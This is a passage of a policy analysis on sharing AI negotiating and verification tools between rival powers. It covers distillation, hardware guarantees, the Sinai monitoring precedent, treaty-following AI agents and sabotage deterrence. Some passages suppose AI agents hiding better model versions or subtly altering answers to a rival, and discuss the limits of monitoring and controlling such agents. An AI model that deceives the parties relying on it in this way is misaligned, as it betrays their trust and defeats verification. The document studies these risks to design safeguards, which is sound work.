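AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a laggard may suspect that the leader is keeping a better one to itself. Released models can understate a company's progress. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from a single jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

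METR saw much more than the public did, but could not share most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This problem would be worse between rivals, because the data that best shows a laggard how far behind it is may also be the most useful for catching up.

Outsiders with extensive access can still disagree with a company about what it has built. METR, which had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign government with only a customer account would have had little basis for judging either way.

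This suspicion matters more the better the hidden version might be. In the earlier example, suppose the leader offers access that seems to close the whole gap. If a hidden version would leave the laggard as badly off as no access at all, the laggard attacks once it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that one exists. If the hidden version would only reduce the laggard's later chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting is still worth 0.37 when the suspicion is correct, and the laggard waits unless it thinks the chance is above two in three. The leader can keep some improvements private without provoking an attack, as long as the laggard believes they are small.

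A neutral evaluator could help by running agreed tests on both the shared version and the best internal one, and telling the laggard only whether the difference was within an agreed limit. Like METR in its arrangement with Anthropic, the evaluator should be able to reveal when the leader had removed something and whether its findings depended on what was removed. The evaluator would still have to find every internal version, and Chinese officials might not accept an American organisation in the role.

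### What leaks through ordinary use

A negotiating tool is usually a general model with special instructions, so a laggard that can negotiate with it can also ask it to write software or solve mathematical problems. The laggard can then train its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate examples produced by a strong "teacher" model.

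Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. In a 2026 project, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had an OpenAI model write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such work itself. Such planning would also be useful in a complicated negotiation.

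According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced computing power. It can preserve selected skills in a system that costs less to run, which might be enough for a laggard that mainly wants to negotiate well. Network access is therefore somewhat less revocable than it looks, because a laggard that had been collecting answers could use them to train a weaker imitation and keep it after a cut-off. The laggard would feel a little safer as a result, but the leader would be less willing to offer access.

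In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies had allegedly shared bulk subscriptions among teams of developers and used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on Chinese users. The agencies said DeepSeek had copied skills including legal work and the ability to act as an agent, both of which an AI arbitrator or negotiator would need. They called this distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

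The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress came from its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). According to Reuters, Chinese officials had said in private talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitment.

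The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave Reuters a measurement that would settle the matter, and both have reasons to favour their own account. Chinese companies have organised whole workflows around distillation, which shows that it is useful but not how far behind they would be without it.

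The answer strongly affects the laggard's motive to attack. If the American official is right, Chinese companies already have an unofficial form of access, and a successful campaign to stop distillation would quickly widen the gap. China would then have more reason to fear waiting, unless Washington offered something to replace that access. If distillation is a minor factor, stopping it would change little, and a leader offering network access would also have less to lose from copying.

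The agencies recommended that American companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful, which gives a laggard another reason to distrust network access. A government using the leader's auditor over a network could not easily tell whether it was receiving altered answers. It could send the same tasks through a neutral country's account and compare the results, much as a third party would test an escrow deposit. But if the leader altered only one answer in a hundred, the laggard would need about 300 tasks instead of 60, and alterations would be harder to detect because models often word their answers differently each time. The laggard would also have to agree with the leader in advance on which uses were legitimate, so that ordinary heavy use was not mistaken for distillation.

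A tool that writes more can leak more. If an auditor returned only a pass or a fail, 10,000 audits would give the laggard 10,000 one-word answers. If a negotiating delegate wrote 50,000 tokens of analysis and argument in each negotiation, 10,000 negotiations would give the laggard 500 million tokens of training material. The leader could hide the delegate's reasoning and show only its offers, but the laggard would be unwise to accept offers without an explanation.

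Copied skills may also end up in weapons. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on more than 80 papers and patents, reports that Chinese military researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. A leader that offered a general model for peaceful negotiation could expect its outputs to be used the same way. Since the laggard is the rival the leader most fears fighting, American officials may find this a stronger objection than any loss of sales.

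### Other risks for the leader

The offer itself creates some of the leader's risks. If the leader shares its tools only with rivals that might attack, other countries have an incentive to look threatening or speed up their own AI programmes to qualify. The offer may also convince a rival that AI bargaining tools matter more than it had thought. Allies may ask why an adversary gets something they do not.

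Each extra user also gives thieves another way to reach the model. Dennis and colleagues add that AI systems may help governments carry out intrusive surveillance or develop weapons. An AI auditor that can find an undeclared training run in a company's records could probably also search bank records for a dissident's donors. A narrow model limited to a fixed set of questions would reduce this risk, but only while the laggard could not retrain it.

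Sharing might also help rivals collude against everyone else. Two powers with the best bargaining and verification tools could divide up markets, fix the price of AI services or settle a smaller country's future without consulting it. Forethought's warning that coordination tools could help price-fixing cartels applies to governments as well.

Cartels often break down because a member can cheat in secret. Verification tools would make that harder, and even slightly faster detection could keep a cartel together. Suppose two powers share a market worth 1 per period by agreeing not to undercut each other, so each earns 0.5. A power that cheated would take the whole market until the other noticed, after which competition would leave neither with any profit. If detection takes k periods and each power values next period's profit at 0.9 times this period's, cheating earns a discounted average of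 1 − 0.9ᵏ per period. That is 0.47 if detection takes six periods, so the cartel holds, but 0.52 if it takes seven, so the cartel collapses.

The countries outside such a partnership would be laggards facing two leaders. American export controls on chips depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which gives those governments some influence over both Washington and Beijing. They might lose part of that influence if the two powers could reliably settle their chip disputes directly. The two leaders could reduce this danger by giving other countries the same auditor and letting them inspect the agreements that affect them, although each additional copy of the auditor could be stolen or misused.

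## Who would enforce the access: an outside guarantor, chips or the threat of sabotage

A laggard that relies on the leader's tools needs a reason to think the leader will keep supplying them. An outside power could watch both sides and tell each what the other was doing. Egypt and Israel relied on an outside power in the Sinai desert in the 1970s. Special processors beside the leader's AI chips could block any tool that the leader had failed to share. The laggard could also threaten to sabotage the leader's data centres if the leader stopped sharing. The processors and this use of sabotage are still proposals.

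### An outside guarantor in Sinai

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt attacked in October 1973 to get it back. When they negotiated a partial Israeli withdrawal in 1975, the main obstacle was the Giddi and Mitla passes, the primary route for tanks across the peninsula. Israel had an electronic listening station there to warn it of an Egyptian attack. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998) describes a compromise in which Israel left the passes but kept its station, Egypt built one nearby, and American civilians watched the passes for both countries.

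Israel had asked for Americans because it did not trust United Nations troops to stay. In May 1967 President Nasser of Egypt had ordered them out of Sinai, and war followed within weeks. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, said later that Washington was "not particularly anxious to play this role" but saw that there would be no agreement without it.

The Americans ran three watch stations and four fields of sensors that picked up vibrations, sounds and heat. About once a month they inspected the two listening stations for forbidden weapons. American aircraft photographed the area every seven to ten days, and either side could ask for an earlier flight. Egypt, Israel and the UN received the results. Both governments insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries so that an alert could reach them within five minutes, according to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an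 official history. The system started work in February 1976, less than six months after the agreement, whereas the nuclear fuel bank took thirteen years.

The sensors went off about 200 times a day, nearly always because of authorised vehicles, aircraft, earth tremors or Bedouin herders with their camels. In almost four years the Americans reported 90 violations, all minor, or one for roughly every 3,200 activations. They attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, and could not identify the aircraft or people behind the other 21. Israel's share was larger partly because the sensors began right at its line but were about five miles from Egypt's. The Americans may have helped more by explaining events that broke no rule. Early on, Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, until the Americans explained the noise.

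The Americans had no power to stop anyone. More than 4,000 UN troops guarded the buffer zone, and a joint commission settled complaints. Yet the American presence seems to have mattered more than the sensors. Vannoni quotes a 1977 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that called the surveillance "of secondary importance to the actual American presence in the area". An army driving through the passes would have had to go past American civilians and offend a government whose goodwill both sides wanted.

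The Americans had to leave if both governments asked, but not if only one did. Washington could also withdraw them if they were in danger or if it decided they were no longer needed. A laggard would want a similar rule for anyone who guaranteed its access, so that the leader could not dismiss the guarantor just before breaking its promise.

Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, found the American equipment "surprisingly modest and old-fashioned". Vannoni considers this an advantage, because both sides could understand the equipment and had little reason to suspect that it was being used for spying. They had to trust the Americans more on the aerial photographs, which American experts interpreted and Washington filtered before passing on the results. But each side still had its own listening station and reconnaissance flights. A laggard with its own verification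 tool, even a mediocre one, would likewise depend less on a guarantor's honesty.

The Sinai arrangement is only moderate evidence that a guarantor can keep the peace. Egypt and Israel both wanted to avoid another war, they signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and neither attempted a surprise attack that would have tested the system. The system was also less relevant to preventive attack. Early warning reduces the advantage of striking first, which is a motive for preemptive attack, but it does much less to reassure a government that expects to be weaker in ten years.

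The United States could act as guarantor between Egypt and Israel because it was far stronger than either and both would accept it. No country is in that position towards the United States and China. Either could also block a UN force, since both have a veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union used its veto to end the UN force in Sinai in July 1979, although Egypt and Israel still wanted monitoring. A group of smaller countries could watch and report, but a US or Chinese leader might not much mind offending them. Those that supply chips and chipmaking machines have the most to withhold, but Beijing would hardly regard them as neutral.

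An outside guarantor might also not understand what it was checking. It could count chips with simple instruments, but it would need strong AI of its own to judge whether the leader was withholding a better negotiating delegate. Outside enforcement is more promising between weaker rivals. The United States could guarantee access between two smaller states, much as it did in Sinai, and a court could do so between two companies.

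### Chips that enforce agreed rules

If no outside power is strong enough to enforce the access, the hardware might help enforce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. The paper is the first of three reports on the idea that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned.

In this design, a second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits beside each AI chip inside a sealed case. It monitors the information going to and from the chip, compares the work with agreed rules and blocks anything that breaks them. The rules might limit the size of a training run, or stop the training until the model has passed safety tests. If someone tampers with the case, the chip disables itself. Because the guarantee processor checks the work locally, the owner does not have to tell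 a rival what its chips are doing.

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares this protection with the Secure Enclave, a part of every iPhone that protects fingerprints and passwords and helps keep corrupted apps from running. (Ammann also worked on the three reports.) It adds that secure cases have protected cryptographic hardware from tampering for more than 20 years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips with the protection built in and devices that engineers could fit to existing chips.

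The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers how rival states could use the system, including to preserve a balance of power. In simpler agreements, the chips only prove to the other side what they have or haven't computed, while in more ambitious ones they enforce common rules. If both countries' chips blocked training runs above an agreed size, for instance, neither would have to fear that the other was about to leap ahead. In Powell's model, slower shifts in power are also less dangerous.

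A promise to share is harder to enforce than a limit on training, because a processor can block a computation but cannot make anyone hand something over. An agreement could address this by making sharing a condition of use. After training a new negotiating delegate, the leader would send an encrypted copy to the third party that runs the escrow, which would test the copy and issue a digitally signed receipt. The guarantee processors in the leader's data centres would check for this receipt and refuse to run the delegate without it.

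The processor would first have to distinguish the delegate from other software, and a program that plans negotiations may look much like one that plans deliveries. A rule covering every model above a certain size would be easier to apply, but the leader would then have to deposit its best general models as well.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest using the chips for a broader bargain, in which some countries give up developing the most advanced models in exchange for subsidised access to other countries' models. A laggard that accepted this would need chips that enforce the leader's promise of access as reliably as they enforce its own promise not to develop such models.

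### Who can change the rules

The rules the processors enforce have to change as AI does. In the flexHEG proposal, the authorised parties, or a large enough group of them, approve each update to the processors' software. A laggard would therefore have to examine the voting rule as closely as the rules themselves. If the leader and its allies have enough votes, they can remove the duty to share. Requiring both the leader and the laggard to sign every change would prevent that, but either could then block a necessary repair.

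If both signatures are necessary and the rules come up for renewal every year, each side's bargaining position depends on what happens if they cannot agree.

| If they cannot agree | Effect on the leader | Effect on the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| The old rules continue | It has to keep sharing | It keeps its access, but new kinds of tool may fall outside the rules |
| The rules lapse and the chips run freely | It can end the sharing by refusing to sign | It loses its protection |
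| The chips stop working | It loses most, because it has more chips | It loses its own chips, but can drive a hard bargain |

The laggard would prefer the old rules to continue. The leader would probably want a way to leave, such as a right to withdraw after two years' notice. That might be enough if its lead was growing slowly, but not if the lead could become decisive within two years.

### What nobody has built

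Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse believe the system is technically feasible, but they add the condition "if we can build flexHEGs at scale". The chips already in data centres do not have guarantee processors, and a leader might keep some of them out of the scheme. If it had five times as many chips as the laggard, it could leave out a fifth of them, and those alone would equal the laggard's entire stock.

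A sealed case that protects a company's secrets from thieves may also not withstand a government that owns the chip and can study it for years. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the design to be public so that all parties can check it, but the laggard would still have to confirm that the chips in the leader's data centres matched the design. If it took apart 300 chips chosen at random, it would have a 95% chance of finding a change that affected one chip in a hundred, but it would probably miss a change that affected one in ten thousand.

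Mathematical methods might one day make some of this unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. These proofs take so much computing power that they are practical only for narrow uses in AI.

Simpler hardware controls may come sooner, though they will not necessarily reassure a rival. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced American chips to verify their location so that officials can detect smuggling. US officials could then learn whether a chip had reached China, but the Chinese government would learn nothing about what American companies were doing with their chips. Hardware can protect a laggard's access only if the laggard shares control of it.

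### AI agents that obey a treaty

The leader could also build its promise into the AI itself. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi call this "treaty-following AI" in a 2025 working paper, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) discusses. They mean an agent that follows its user's instructions but refuses to violate a particular treaty. Before acting, it uses some computing time to check whether its plan is legal. If the treaty covered access to bargaining tools, the leader's agents might refuse to hide a better version from the laggard or to alter the answers the laggard received.

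*Mind The Gap* questions the assumption that an AI can make such a legal judgement and act on it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that making AI agents follow the law is already difficult, and that current methods may not work for faster and smarter agents. It also predicts that agents will help write and enforce laws. An AI delegate bound by an access treaty might therefore negotiate the treaty's next version and agree to looser terms.

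The laggard would have to verify all this. Patell and Guest's doubts about unreliable refusals and hidden systems apply here too, and the leader could also retrain the agent after a test. Guarantee processors could help by running only models whose digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the weights) matched that of the model the two sides had tested. The match would confirm that the same model was running, but it wouldn't show how that model would behave.

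A treaty-following agent would also do little to prevent the simplest violation, closing the laggard's account, because an employee can do that without AI. The agent's refusal would matter more for violations that take skill or many hours, such as doctoring the records auditors read.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A laggard without a guarantor or hardware it trusts could still threaten to damage the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could prevent any country from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". Their argument does not cover sharing bargaining tools.

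A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, and one that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have reason to stop a country from building it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals also have the means, because AI companies train their models in huge data centres that are hard to hide, their security is often lax, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. A country that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make the threat of sabotage more predictable by discussing what would provoke it, starting with milder measures, and adding ways to verify what each side is doing.

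Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each one is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that threatens it:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%).
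- The United States would then back down and not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. He also cites nuclear deterrence and the chance that China would rather steal the technology as reasons for doubt. On these estimates, a leader would more likely than not press ahead despite the threat.

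Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. A country that reached superintelligence might be able to prevent an attack, which gives its rival a reason to strike early and on poor information. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and in some fields before others, so that no single moment would justify a war. He would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects able to survive an attack.

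Several critics focus on what would trigger the sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line, and finds that its current form fails them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of superintelligence.)

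Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments could treat fully automated AI research as a red line. They cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems keen to test how destructive it would have to be. They say any race to superintelligence would create the danger of a mistaken attack, with or without MAIM.

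They are probably right that the danger exists anyway, but a policy of open threats could still make it worse. Automated research may also be harder to identify than they suggest, since even METR, which had access to Anthropic, disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold.

### Sharing under threat

A red line would be easier to draw for access to bargaining and verification tools, since the laggard can usually tell whether a service is working. But if a threat protects that access, the leader may keep sharing only because the laggard could still attack, even though sharing is supposed to remove the laggard's motive for attack. Stafford and Trager describe a similar situation, in which the leader shares because the laggard could still resume the race.

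The tension eases if the laggard has a motive to attack only when the sharing stops. In the earlier example of fighting now or waiting, a laggard with secure access to the whole tool waits, but if the leader cuts off that access before the gap opens, the laggard does better by attacking. The leader can foresee this, so it has reason to keep sharing. But if the laggard notices the cutoff only after the leader's advantage has matured, attacking is worth 0.10, no more than the laggard would get from the leader in peace, and the threat of attack no longer deters the leader. The laggard therefore needs to find out early if the leader breaks its promise, which is another reason to share verification tools first.

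War would be an extreme response to losing a piece of software, so a threat of limited sabotage might be easier to believe. In an invented example, the laggard would lose 8 by carrying out sabotage, mostly through retaliation. Against that loss, it would gain 3 by sabotaging a leader that was still sharing, or 15 by sabotaging one that had stopped. The leader would gain 10 by stopping but lose 30 if sabotaged, so it keeps sharing as long as it thinks the chance of sabotage is above one in three. The table shows how the threat can fail in this example.

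| Situation | Laggard's gain from sabotage while the leader shares | Gain after a cut-off | Cost to the laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 15 | 8 | The laggard attacks only after a cut-off |
| The leader protects its data centres better | 1 | 5 | 8 | The laggard never attacks, so the leader can stop sharing |
| The leader threatens severe retaliation | 3 | 15 | 20 | The laggard never attacks, so the leader can stop sharing |
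| The leader's weapons also pull ahead | 12 | 24 | 8 | The laggard attacks even while the leader shares |

Better protection against sabotage makes the leader safer but weakens the threat that keeps it sharing. Mazarr wants resilient data centres, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might oppose the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into each other's projects and sabotage them without bombing them. A leader would find it hard to justify leaving its most valuable industry exposed, especially as criminals and other governments could use the same weaknesses.

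A laggard might also mistake a fault for a broken promise. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that the leader cuts off access and a 20% chance of a technical failure that looks the same. Only one apparent cut-off in eleven would be deliberate. If engineers fix 95% of the failures within two weeks, about two in three of the interruptions that last longer would be deliberate. The laggard could avoid most mistakes by waiting and asking questions, as Egypt and Israel did when they heard unexplained gunfire. But it can safely wait only if the gap will not open in the meantime.

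Sabotage is also a poor way to take a tool from the leader. Training a large model requires a big data centre, but a finished delegate or auditor may run on a few dozen chips that the leader can put almost anywhere. The laggard could delay the next version, but the leader would probably keep the current one. The threat of sabotage is therefore better at enforcing a promise to share regular updates than a promise to share one decisive tool.

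Sharing with one lagging country also wouldn't remove another's motive to attack. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China could make Russia more anxious.

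*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recommends cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, as an alternative to racing. Deterrence is least likely to undermine the cooperation it protects if the laggard can carry out its threat without attacking anything.

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on AI strategy, uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. Someone making a threat promises to do something that would hurt them and that they might prefer not to do when the time comes, while someone giving a warning describes what they would do anyway out of self-interest. A warning is therefore less provocative and needs no special proof of resolve.

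For example, a laggard might let the leader's inspectors into its data centres while both sides use the same AI auditor. The laggard could warn that it would suspend the inspections if it lost the auditor, because it could no longer check the leader in return. Suspending them would hurt nobody, and the laggard could readmit the inspectors as soon as the auditor worked again. If the leader valued the inspections enough, the laggard would never have to act on the warning.

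Suppose the inspections are worth 6 per period to the leader, and it values the next period at 0.9 times the present one. An endless series of inspections is worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60. The leader would keep sharing ordinary updates if withholding one would gain it 5, but it would not share a new version if withholding that would gain it 100. To get the new version, the laggard would need a stronger threat or a larger bond.
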